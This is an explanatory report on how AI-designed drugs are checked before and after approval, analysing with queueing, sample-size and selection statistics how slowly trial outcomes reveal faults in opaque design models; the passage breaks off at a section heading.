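# Judging AI-designed drugs by their trial results: what slow, expensive outcome checks can and cannot detect

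## How an AI-designed drug is made, and what is checked before approval

An AI-discovered drug is a medicine for which a machine-learning system largely proposed the molecule or its target. The target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. There is no agreed standard for how much the system must contribute, and companies apply the label to anything from a compound that software designed atom by atom to an old one that an algorithm matched with a new disease. All these drugs must pass the same kinds of trials as any other before doctors may prescribe them. The trials take years and are expensive, and chance makes their results less certain.

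People who study AI oversight also have reason to look at this industry, because AI systems now produce opaque designs, meaning that people cannot tell from the system why it chose them. One response is to ignore the reasons and judge each design by its results, as medicine has long done with the designs of human chemists. Another is to check the design, or the reasoning behind it, before the results come in. For language models, judging the steps of reasoning is called process supervision. How much either approach can catch depends first on what people inspect between choosing a disease to treat and approving a drug for it.

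### From disease to approved drug

Work usually begins with the choice of a target, a protein that researchers think helps cause the disease. They hope that blocking or boosting it will help patients. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the protein. Traditionally, they test a large collection of compounds against the target, keep the few that bind to it, and gradually alter those until one is potent, survives in the blood and leaves other proteins alone. Ramadurai and Banerjee (2026), in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, recall that much faster screening in the early 2000s changed how companies found their starting molecules but did not raise the share of drugs that won approval. Many of the new compounds failed later, for reasons the screens could not predict.

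The compound that survives this work, called the candidate, goes into laboratory and animal tests, known as non-clinical or preclinical tests. If the compound looks safe enough, human trials begin. Phase 1 typically involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and establishes what doses they tolerate. In Phase 2, doctors give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for the first evidence of benefit. Phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in a larger trial, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then sends its whole file on the drug to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks.

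Ramadurai and Banerjee put the average cost of bringing a drug to market above $2 billion and the time from identifying a target to approval at more than 12 years. Almost 90% of the candidates that enter human trials are never approved. Average costs usually include spending on failures, so at one success in ten, the figure for each approved drug also covers about nine failed candidates.

AI has so far shortened the early part of drug development. Insilico Medicine, a company that builds its pipeline around AI, took a programme for lung scarring from target to candidate in about 18 months, compared with the three to five years that Ramadurai and Banerjee give as the norm. This does not shorten the trials, which have been getting longer. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that development times across the industry in 2025 matched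 the longest of the past decade because trials ran longer, in large part due to slow enrolment, and because companies left longer gaps between trials.

Accounts differ on why drugs fail. Ramadurai and Banerjee attribute a substantial portion of failures at every stage to safety problems. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) summarises a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that found AI-derived drugs stuck at the same point as conventional ones, in Phase 2, where a company has to show that its drug works. Roland's figures, though from a small sample, fit that second account, since AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 unusually often and Phase 2 about as often as their peers. The difference matters for oversight because laboratory and animal tests can warn of a good deal of toxicity but are much worse at showing that a drug will fail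 to help.

### Where AI enters, and what people cannot read

Most of the AI-enabled programmes in Roland's comparison used AI to design the molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful did both. A few used it to choose which disease, or which subset of patients, a molecule should treat. Insilico's drug rentosertib, which blocks a protein called TNIK, is a well-known example of using AI both to find the target and to design the molecule.

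In target discovery, the software produces a ranked list of proteins. It scores each one by combining genetic data, measurements of gene activity, published papers and other data. A biologist can look up the top protein and judge whether it is a plausible target. It is harder to find out why that protein ranked above the fortieth, because the score may depend on thousands of weak signals whose weights were learned in training. The same problem arises when software ranks diseases or groups of patients.

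Molecule design relies on generative models, which are trained on known structures and produce new ones. In older practice, software or chemists proposed many molecules, then discarded those that looked toxic or that the body would clear too fast. Ramadurai and Banerjee describe newer platforms that apply these criteria while generating molecules and feed laboratory results straight back into the model. This may well yield better molecules, but it also removes a stage at which a chemist could see which molecules were rejected and why.

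Besides the generator, developers use models that predict how a molecule will behave before anyone makes it. Some treat the molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and pass information along the bonds, so a change at one end can alter the prediction for a region several bonds away. Others use flat drawings like those in chemistry textbooks and detect shapes associated with toxicity. Engineers often build these from networks already trained on ordinary photographs. One weakness Ramadurai and Banerjee list is that an image-based model's prediction can change when the same molecule is drawn differently or rotated, even though its chemistry is the same.

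Developers combine such models because no single one is enough. Ramadurai and Banerjee list at least four routes to liver injury alone: toxic breakdown products, damage to the cell's energy supply, blocked export of bile salts, and an immune attack. They also point to tools that make the predictions easier to interpret, such as heat maps that mark the atoms with the most influence on the result. Chemists can use these maps as a sanity check, but a model may be sensitive to the right atoms for a bad reason.

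Predictions of how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein have improved fast. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2026) reviews Boltz-2, an open model that predicts both the shape of a protein with a drug attached and how tightly they bind. In a blind contest over 140 protein–molecule pairs, Boltz-2 beat the submitted entries, some of which had taken weeks to prepare, but the pairs covered only two targets. On another benchmark, it came close to the accuracy of a standard physics-based calculation in roughly a thousandth of the computing time.

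Niazi's main worry is that such benchmark scores, which measure success on old data, don't reliably predict success on new molecules. Researchers also seldom publish the failures. Even small errors in binding energy matter, because binding strength depends exponentially on it. An error of one kilocalorie per mole, which is modest for this kind of calculation, changes the predicted strength by a factor of about five.

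### The molecule is open to study even when the model is not

The model is opaque, but the molecule it designs is an ordinary chemical. A laboratory that has never seen the software can make the molecule, confirm its structure, measure how tightly it binds to its target protein, crystallise the two together to see where it binds, and test it on hundreds of other proteins that it should not affect. Such measurements form the third of four tiers of evidence in Niazi's framework, above reproducible output and good benchmark scores and below clinical evidence.

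An AI-designed molecule comes without an explanation of how it works, as does one found by screening. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts.

The target is harder to check. Laboratory tests can show that a drug blocks a protein, but not that blocking it helps people who have the disease, and animals with an artificial version of the disease are often poor stand-ins. If biologists chose the target, there is usually evidence from genetics and earlier experiments to debate. If the target came from an opaque ranking, biologists can look for such evidence afterwards, but they may find little, and then nearly all the evidence has to come from the trial. Dependence on trial results should therefore be greatest for the programmes in which AI found the target, which are the minority in Roland's count and the more scientifically novel.

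### Outcome checks, mechanistic checks and the lag between them

Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule that blocks an enzyme the liver uses to make cholesterol, and a company hopes it will prevent heart attacks.

An **outcome check** tests a design only by its results in the world, and it works whether or not anyone understands the design. For this drug, the check is to give it to several thousand people and a placebo to several thousand more, wait some years, and count the heart attacks. The number of heart attacks is the trial's **endpoint**, the measurement the company and the regulator use to judge the drug.

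A **mechanistic check** tests whether the design works the way it is supposed to, before the outcome is known. Here that means measuring whether the molecule reaches the liver and shuts down the enzyme.

The company could also measure cholesterol in the blood, which would respond within weeks. Cholesterol would then be a **surrogate endpoint**, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case heart attacks. This differs from a mechanistic check, though the two are easy to confuse. Cholesterol might fall because the drug makes people feel sick and eat less, even if the enzyme is as active as before. The drug might also shut down the enzyme and lower cholesterol as planned without changing the number of heart attacks.

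The **lag** is the time between choosing a design and learning its outcome. If the company chooses the molecule in 2026, it might have a cholesterol reading from volunteers in 2029 and a count of heart attacks in 2036, which makes the lag ten years. In the meantime, the system that proposed the molecule can propose hundreds more with any fault it has still uncorrected.

### What regulators ask about the design model

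Regulators' documents come close to supporting the claim that society judges the AI model that designs a drug, as distinct from the drug itself, only by the drug's trial results.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA proposes seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and rates the risk if the model is wrong. It then plans how to show that the model can be trusted, carries out the plan, writes up the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. Under "Scope", FDA states that the guidance "does not address the use of AI models (1) in drug discovery". In a footnote, FDA acknowledges that a drug's life cycle generally includes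 discovery, but excludes discovery from its own use of the term.

Whether a model is in scope depends on how it is used, not on its type. FDA covers uses such as cutting the number of animal studies, predicting how the body handles a drug, and sorting reports of side effects after launch. A network that predicts liver damage would therefore be out of scope while a company uses it to choose between candidates, but in scope once the company submits the network's predictions to justify testing on fewer animals.

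FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in October 2026, still treats it as a draft. In mid-November, FDA (2026) said that it was advancing a regulatory framework for "super intelligence" as a priority. A presidential order now requires that term in place of AI. Tala Fakhouri, a former AI policy official at the agency, told PharmaVoice that FDA's policy on companies' use of AI had not changed and that she expected no change. She said that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year. A final version would still be advice, because FDA's guidance documents are generally not binding.

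FDA does see plenty of AI at other points in the process. Its drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, Fakhouri said in remarks reported by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The tools she listed are used to select patients for trials, predict outcomes, model doses or monitor for harm after launch. PhRMA, the American drug makers' lobby, asked FDA to state that it has no authority over models that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies, according to RAPS.

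The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) gives drug discovery one paragraph. It says AI in discovery can be "low regulatory impact if non-optimal performance only affects the developer". The reasoning is that a company with a bad design model wastes its own money. If the model's results are part of the evidence the company submits, EMA expects the company to follow the principles for non-clinical work. It also expects the company, not the agency, to review the models and datasets for bias.

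By contrast, when a clinical trial uses a high-stakes model that EMA has not already vetted for that use, the agency may ask for the model's full architecture, development logs and training data. EMA generally prefers transparent models but accepts black-box models where developers can show that interpretable ones perform poorly. A company does not have to show this for a design model that is never part of its submission.

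EMA's reasoning on discovery holds only as far as later tests catch the mistakes, and even then the developer is not quite the only one affected. When a design model is weak, volunteers and patients also end up in trials of drugs that do nothing for them. Animal tests and cautious dosing prevent much of the direct harm, but participants still lose time and may miss a better trial.

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), the newest text it shares with FDA, sets out ten short principles. They call for a clear role for each model, traceable data, and attention to interpretability as well as predictive performance. They apply to AI "used to generate or analyse evidence" about drugs, and name the non-clinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing phases. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reads them as also covering early research, and adds that they have no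 legal force. That reading is possible because the list of phases is open-ended, but a model that suggests a molecule and contributes no evidence to the approval file hardly fits the quoted description.

The EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 wording, does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to their output. *Recital 25* in the Act's preamble, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, takes the exemption to cover AI dedicated to medicines research. Pinsent Masons' *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question* reports EFPIA's further argument that, even without the exemption, most such AI would not be subject to the Act's strict rules because it appears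 on neither of the lists that define high-risk systems.

When Pinsent Masons, another law firm, published that analysis in August 2025, the European Commission had not said whether it agreed. Under a later part of the same recital, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act still applies to any other AI system that researchers use. A design model built only for the laboratory is therefore probably exempt, but a general-purpose chatbot does not become exempt because a chemist asks it for targets. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the wording of *Article 2*, which contains the exemption, is no longer exactly what it was when EFPIA made its case.

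### The tests that stand between the model and the patient

The drug is checked much more closely than the model. Companies normally carry out the non-clinical studies listed below before the first human dose, and in some cases alongside the trials. The main safety studies follow the record-keeping rules known as Good Laboratory Practice.

| Study | What the laboratory does | Error it can expose |
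|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | Measures binding, potency and effects in cells and diseased animals | The molecule misses its target or hits others |
| Pharmacokinetics | Tracks how the body absorbs, spreads, breaks down and removes the drug | Too little drug reaches the right tissue |
| General toxicology | Gives repeated doses, usually to one rodent and one non-rodent species, and examines the organs | Organ damage, or too narrow a gap between useful and harmful doses |
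| Genetic toxicology | Looks for DNA damage in bacteria, cells and sometimes animals | A risk of mutations and cancer |
| Safety pharmacology | Monitors heart, breathing and nervous system | Sudden dangers such as a disturbed heart rhythm |
| Reproductive and cancer studies | Follows fertility, offspring and tumours, mostly later in development | Slow harms that short trials would miss |

So the molecule is not judged only by its trial results. If a generative model favours toxic or unstable compounds, these studies will reveal the problem within a year or two, long before Phase 3, without anyone examining how the model works. The pharmacology work is fully a mechanistic check, although regulators permit a first human trial mainly on the basis of the safety data.

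These studies are a strong safeguard partly because they don't depend on the model, but safety evidence could become less independent. FDA and EMA both hope that AI will reduce animal testing by predicting toxicity. If a company uses one toxicity network to steer its generator and then submits predictions from a similar network as safety evidence, a toxic effect that both networks miss would go undetected at both stages. The regulators' guidance would at least apply to the second network, because its predictions would be part of the submission.

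None of the studies in the table settles whether the target matters in human disease. For a target chosen from an opaque ranking, the first real test of that is usually Phase 2. The studies also don't link a drug's results to the model that designed it. Reviewers assess drugs one application at a time, and current FDA and EMA guidance doesn't require a company to tell them which system proposed a failed candidate. They could therefore see ten failures from one design model without knowing that the failures were connected.

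## Statistical theory: how delay and noise slow the detection of errors

Even if regulators asked which model had designed each failed drug, and someone kept a tally for every model, the tally would take years to show anything. Results come back long after the model has been put to work on other designs, and because most drugs fail anyway, a few extra failures could easily be due to chance.

### Designs in progress

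If a company's AI system proposes ten drug candidates a year and each takes six years to reach a Phase 2 result, the company will have 60 designs under way when the first result arrives.

Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the same number. It relates the average number of items in a system (L) to the average rate at which they arrive (λ) and the average time each one spends there (W):

L = λ × W

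If ten new designs arrive each year and each waits six years, 10 × 6 = 60 designs are waiting at any time. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves the general rule in a few lines and explains that it holds because each item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. Together, 60 waiting designs accumulate 60 years of waiting each year, which equals the total wait of ten new designs at six years each.

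The law holds even when arrivals are uneven, but it describes averages over a period, so a growing company can have far more designs in progress than its past average suggests. A company that started 10 designs in its first year, 20 in its second, and so on up to 60 in its sixth would have 210 under way when the first result came in.

Suppose the system has a fault that laboratory and animal tests don't reveal. It tends to target proteins that become more active in sick people, but for many of these proteins, the disease causes the extra activity, so blocking it doesn't help patients. All 60 designs could share this fault before anyone sees a Phase 2 result.

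Six years is an approximation, and the lag is longer for anything that only Phase 3 can show. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, put the average time from Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years for 2011–2020, but that average covers only approved drugs. Little's law needs the average over all drugs, including those that fail and leave the queue earlier, so 10.5 years is too long to use here.

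AI is likely to raise the rate of new designs more than it shortens the lag. If a company doubled its output to 20 designs a year and cut a year from the early work, it would have 100 designs in progress instead of 60. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while physical testing stays slow and expensive. Money and volunteers therefore limit how many designs enter trials, which puts some limit on the number in progress. But designs that can't get a place have to wait, which adds to the lag. With ten places a year, a backlog of 40 designs adds four years.

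### Old results for a new model

Developers keep updating a model during the six years it takes to get results. If the company releases a new version every year, the first results for version 1 arrive as version 7 comes into use. By then, an update may have removed the fault or introduced a different one, and the results for version 1 can't show whether either has happened.

Each version also produces very few results. At ten designs a year, a version with a true success rate of 40% would average four successes, and one with a rate of 30% would average three. The better version will produce three or fewer successes 38% of the time, and the worse one 65% of the time. A company that saw three successes would learn almost nothing about which version it had.

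Pooling trial results from several versions of an AI system can detect a fault that they all share, such as an uncorrected bias in the training data. But if a fault entered with one update, the results of the other versions would dilute the evidence of it.

### How many results reveal a worse system

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for this kind of problem. It was written with factory defects in mind, but works equally well for failed drugs. If p₀ is the known success rate and p₁ the rate the company wants to be able to detect, the number of results it needs is at least

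N = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The constants a and b depend on how much error the company will accept. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), a is 1.96 and b is 0.84.

Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the industry's Phase 2 success rate at 28% for 2014–2023, which is close to the 30% benchmark used here. To show that a system with a true rate of 40% beats that benchmark, a company needs about 172 completed trials. Detecting a fall from a known 40% to 30% takes about 182. Both figures assume that the company knows the starting rate. If it has to compare two systems and knows neither rate, it needs about 356 completed trials for each, by the standard two-group formula.

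The next table converts the 182 results into years, with the six-year lag and the generous assumption that every design reaches Phase 2.

| Designs a year | In progress at the first result | Years to collect 182 results | Years from first design to detection | Faulty designs started by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 212 |
| 10 | 60 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 242 |
| 20 | 120 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 302 |
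| 50 | 300 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 482 |
| 100 | 600 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 782 |

A company that works faster discovers the error sooner, but it also starts more faulty designs before then. The total is always 182 finished trials plus the number in progress. Noise is the bigger problem below about 30 designs a year, because the finished trials make up most of the total, and delay is the bigger problem above that rate. No single company is likely to run 100 Phase 2 trials a year, but a model that many companies license might supply that many designs.

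Outcome checks are a reasonable defence against a disastrous model but a poor one against a mediocre model, because smaller declines take many more results to detect. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 20% would take about 43 results, while detecting a fall to 35% would take more than 740. If the system stopped producing useful drugs altogether, six failures in a row would be enough to reveal the problem, since a system with a 40% success rate has less than a 5% chance of six straight failures.

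In practice the company would need more results than this, because a Phase 2 trial is an unreliable test. Suppose a useful drug passes its trial 80% of the time and a useless one passes 5% of the time. If the share of useful drugs falls from 40% to 30%, the observed success rate falls only from 35% to 27.5%, and the company needs about 306 results instead of 182. Many candidates also never reach Phase 2. If half drop out earlier, the figures in the third column of the table double.

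The formula also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Success rates differ between diseases, so a company that moved from skin conditions to Alzheimer's disease would see more failures even if its model had not changed. The company could adjust for the disease, but it would then be comparing even smaller groups of trials.

### Looking at results as they arrive

A sensible company would look at its early results before all 182 were in. Statisticians have studied early looks mostly within single trials, where they use **group-sequential designs**. The researchers plan several interim analyses in advance. At each one they compare the patients on the drug with those on the placebo, and stop if the difference is above an upper boundary (the drug works) or below a lower one (it probably doesn't). The upper boundary is stricter than the threshold for a single analysis, because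 each additional look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Stopping early because the difference is large also tends to exaggerate the drug's effect, a form of the winner's curse.

Stopping a trial early can greatly reduce the number of patients it needs. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) works out the best possible designs and averages their size over a range of drug effects. If every patient's result were available immediately, a trial with two analyses would need 23.5% fewer patients on average than one of fixed size. The saving would be 29.6% with three analyses and 33.7% with five.

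But patients keep enrolling while researchers wait for earlier patients' results. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) gives the example of a trial with up to 200 patients, in which eight join each month and doctors measure the outcome a year after treatment starts. The first analysis takes place when 66 patients have results. By then another 96 have enrolled, so stopping the trial would reduce enrollment by only 38. The researchers could pause recruitment while they wait, but the trial would take longer.

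The share of the savings lost depends mainly on the ratio of the delay to the recruitment period. Hampson and Jennison found that the savings fall by about half as this ratio rises from zero to a quarter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that conventional designs lose at least half the saving once the ratio passes a quarter. Even a two-month delay with a two-year recruitment period removed 21% to 34% of the saving, depending on the number of analyses.

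In one real trial, outcomes would have come too late for early analyses to reduce the number of patients enrolled. The trial, of agomelatine for schizophrenia, planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months and judge each one after 24 weeks. Its public registration does not give the stopping rules, so Mukherjee and colleagues tried several. Under the rules that best matched the planned size, all 220 patients would have enrolled by the first analysis, while a trial with no early analyses would have needed 214.

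The late patients also add little information. In an example that Hampson and Jennison based on a cholesterol trial, these patients' results reversed the earlier decision at most 1% of the time. Such reversals can still matter when a result is close to the boundary, and Hampson and Jennison designed their tests to include the late data from the outset.

They also found that researchers can recover part of the saving by using an earlier measurement that tends to move with the final one. In a trial of whether a drug prevents bone fractures over five years, for instance, researchers can measure bone density after one year to help decide whether to keep recruiting, but still judge the drug by fractures. This is a more cautious use of a surrogate endpoint than letting it decide whether the drug works, because if density predicts fractures poorly, the trial only loses efficiency.

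Mukherjee and colleagues found that group-sequential trials still finish sooner on average than fixed ones when delays are long, because stopping early lets researchers skip the rest of recruitment.

The same reasoning applies, at least roughly, to a company monitoring its design model, with drugs in place of patients. At ten designs a year, starting 182 of them takes about 18 years. A six-year lag is a third of that time, which is long enough to lose more than half the saving. At 20 designs a year, starting them takes half as long, so the lag is two thirds of the time. Checking the tally every year would reveal poor results sooner, but most of the designs that an early warning might have prevented would already be under way.

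### What delay costs a system that learns from its results

Besides using trial results to detect faults, the company might use them to improve the model as they arrive. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies the general form of this problem, in which a program makes a series of choices and learns only later how good each one was. For example, a website must choose an advert for the next visitor before it knows whether the last one clicked. The usual measure of the program's performance is regret, the difference between the reward it collects and the reward the best fixed strategy would have collected.

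Researchers found that the harm from delay depends on the largest number of results still awaited at any one time. In drug design, this is the largest number of designs in progress at once.

How the number of outstanding results affects regret depends on the setting. In what computer scientists call a stochastic problem, chance affects each outcome but the odds stay the same. In this setting, delay adds regret roughly in proportion to the number of outstanding results. With 60 outstanding, the program makes about 60 choices with less information than it would otherwise have had, and then catches up. Over thousands of choices, the added regret per choice becomes negligible.

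In an adversarial problem, the odds can change in any way, and delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues' method runs many copies of an ordinary learning program. After making a choice, a copy waits for the result before choosing again, and a free copy makes the next choice in the meantime. No copy has to deal with delay, but with 60 results outstanding there are 61 copies, and each learns from about one sixty-first of the evidence. For a typical program, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, the guaranteed limit on total regret rises by a factor of √61, or nearly eight. This is a worst-case limit, and Joulani and colleagues don't know whether a better method exists for problems where the program sees only part of the outcome.

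Drug design is probably closer to the stochastic case for faults that persist from one version to the next, since human biology hardly changes in six years. But existing treatments improve, so a new drug has to beat a stronger comparison, a difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues also raise. The more the diseases, comparisons and models change, the less an old result helps with the next design. The theory also assumes, optimistically, that every result eventually arrives. Companies drop some drugs for lack of money or because a rival got there first, so nobody finds out whether those designs were any good.

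### Harms too rare for the trials to show

A drug can pass all its trials and still injure a small share of the people who take it. If each patient has probability p of being harmed, the chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if researchers see no cases among n patients, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the **rule of three**. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said that it holds for groups of more than 30.

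In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted how many patients companies studied before approval for 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. They compared the counts with an international guideline for drugs that people take long-term for conditions that don't threaten their lives. Under the guideline, companies should study at least 1,000 people in total, including 100 who take the drug for a year.

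| People studied | Source of the number | Rate of harm that zero cases cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Guideline minimum for one year of use | 1 in 33 |
| 333 | Median for drugs against rare diseases | 1 in 111 |
| 1,000 | Guideline minimum in total | 1 in 333 |
| 1,787 | Median for other drugs | 1 in 596 |

The numbers have been falling. The median for all the medicines together was about 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly been below 900 since 2017.

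If a drug causes a harm in one patient in 2,000, there is a 41% chance that none of the 1,787 people in the trials will suffer it. If a million people then take the drug, about 500 will. This assumes the harm is so distinctive that doctors would recognise a single case. A slight increase in the risk of heart attacks is harder to detect, because many patients would have had one anyway. Researchers then have to compare rates between two groups, which takes far more people.

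Rare harms therefore tend to surface after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events, which were safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications. These events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. Among those 71, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Since trials before approval also take years, more than a decade can pass between choosing a molecule and learning that it has a serious side effect.

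Short trials are part of the explanation. According to The Hospitalist's report on the same research, most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Some harms take much longer to appear or to be recognised. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older study in which only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch.

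Faster approval seems to leave more safety problems to be discovered after launch. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs with accelerated approval, which FDA can grant on early evidence such as a surrogate endpoint, had about twice the rate of later safety events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found later safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020, a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the 69% is not comparable with their percentage.

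If a design model tended to produce drugs with some rare form of toxicity, knowing which drugs came from it would let researchers pool their trial results. Ten drugs tested in 1,787 patients each would give a pool of almost 18,000 people, enough for about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm as rare as 1 in 6,000. But this works only if the drugs share the same harm and someone thinks to combine the results.

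### When delay matters less

Delay is less worrying when designs are independent, developers release them in stages, and the harm is reversible. An error then affects only one design, reaches few people, and does no lasting damage. Drug trials meet these conditions to varying degrees.

The great strength of trials is that they release a drug in stages. Many of the 60 designs in progress are still in animals or in Phase 1, and even in Phase 2 a faulty drug reaches few patients, under close supervision. At approval, however, a drug can go from a few thousand people to millions. FDA has responded partly by extending the stages beyond approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards evaluating drugs throughout their life, with more of the evidence coming after approval. That helps to catch rare harms, but where approval rests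 on fewer and shorter trials, patients also take the drug while researchers are still collecting evidence they might once have had before approval.

The assumption that outcomes are independent is much more doubtful. Two drugs from the same model share its training data and scoring method, and models from different companies may have learned from the same public databases. Tomašev and colleagues list a loss of diversity in ideas among the concerns about AI in science. Shared faults make the tally less informative. If the outcomes of ten designs have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information about the model's long-run success rate as five independent outcomes would.

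When designs share a fault, a single failure can be a warning about all the others, provided that someone works out why the drug failed. A count of successes and failures can't supply that explanation, but measurements taken during the trial might. If they showed that the drug reached its target and blocked it fully, and patients still got no better, the company would have a reason to re-examine every design that relied on the same kind of evidence, without waiting for another 181 results.

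Many side effects fade after doctors stop a drug. The FDA can also change how doctors use a drug without withdrawing it, and only three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals. But stopping a drug can't undo a death or a destroyed liver, or give back the time that a patient with a progressive disease spent on a drug that didn't work.

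## Decision theory: how selection inflates the candidates that survive

A company that can't wait for 182 results has to act on the few it has, and it will fund the candidates that look best. On average, those candidates turn out worse than they looked, even when everyone runs the trials honestly. A candidate's results depend on both how good it is and luck, so choosing the candidates with the best results selects for both.

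### Why promising trials overstate the effect

Suppose a drug truly lowers blood pressure by 5 points. A small Phase 2 trial measures the effect with a standard error of 5 points, so chance typically moves the result up or down by about that much. To reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, the measured fall must be at least 9.8 points, almost twice the true effect. About one trial in six will reach that threshold, and those trials will show an average fall of 12.5 points. With four times as many patients, the standard error halves. About half the trials then succeed, and their average is 6.9 points, much closer to the true effect.

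Selection tends to favor drugs whose effects were overestimated, which is called the **winner's curse**. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the overestimate grows with the standard error and with a stricter threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. A company that demands more striking Phase 2 results will take fewer useless drugs forward, but it will overestimate the effects of the drugs it selects by a larger margin.

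Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated this inflation from the main results of 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated that the median trial had only a 13% chance of reaching significance, given its treatment's true effect. When such a trial does reach significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Across all the trials, a result that only just reached significance typically overstated the effect by a factor of 1.7.

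Most trials have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect that doctors would consider worthwhile, but many treatments turn out to have smaller effects. So the researchers who ran these trials had not necessarily planned them badly.

### Shrinking the estimate

The usual correction is to pull a noisy result back towards what similar drugs have achieved. Let b be the trial's estimate of the effect and se its standard error. Suppose that the true effects of similar drugs follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. This curve is called the prior, because it describes what the company could have expected before the trial. The best estimate after the trial is then

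b* = b × τ² / (τ² + se²)

and the variance of the remaining uncertainty is τ²se² / (τ² + se²). If similar drugs have an average effect other than zero, the same fraction applies to the distance between b and that average.

If a trial shows a fall of 10 points with a standard error of 5, in a field where τ is also 5, the fraction is one half. The best estimate is then a fall of 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If a trial four times as large showed the same 10-point fall, the best estimate would be 8 points. The correction therefore matters most for small trials, such as the published Phase 2 trial of rentosertib.

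Shrinkage still works even when the company looked at the result only because it was good. Van Zwet and Cator showed that as the threshold for selecting a result rises, the bias in the raw estimate grows while the bias in the shrunken estimate vanishes.

That holds only if the prior is right, and the prior has a lot of influence in small trials. If τ were 2 in the example instead of 5, the best estimate would be a fall of 1.4 points, and if τ were 10, it would be a fall of 8 points. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this kind of analysis is arguably most sensitive to the prior when the results have been selected.

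In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) propose estimating the prior from a large collection of earlier studies. They offer this as a better default than no prior, but not as a substitute for detailed knowledge of the problem. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* tested a prior based on the Cochrane trials and found that the shrunken estimates were more accurate than the raw ones, whether or not the trial had reached significance.

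A prior based on ordinary treatments may be too pessimistic for AI-discovered drugs, but so few of these drugs have finished Phase 2 that nobody can yet estimate a separate prior with much confidence.

### Carrying a lucky result into Phase 3

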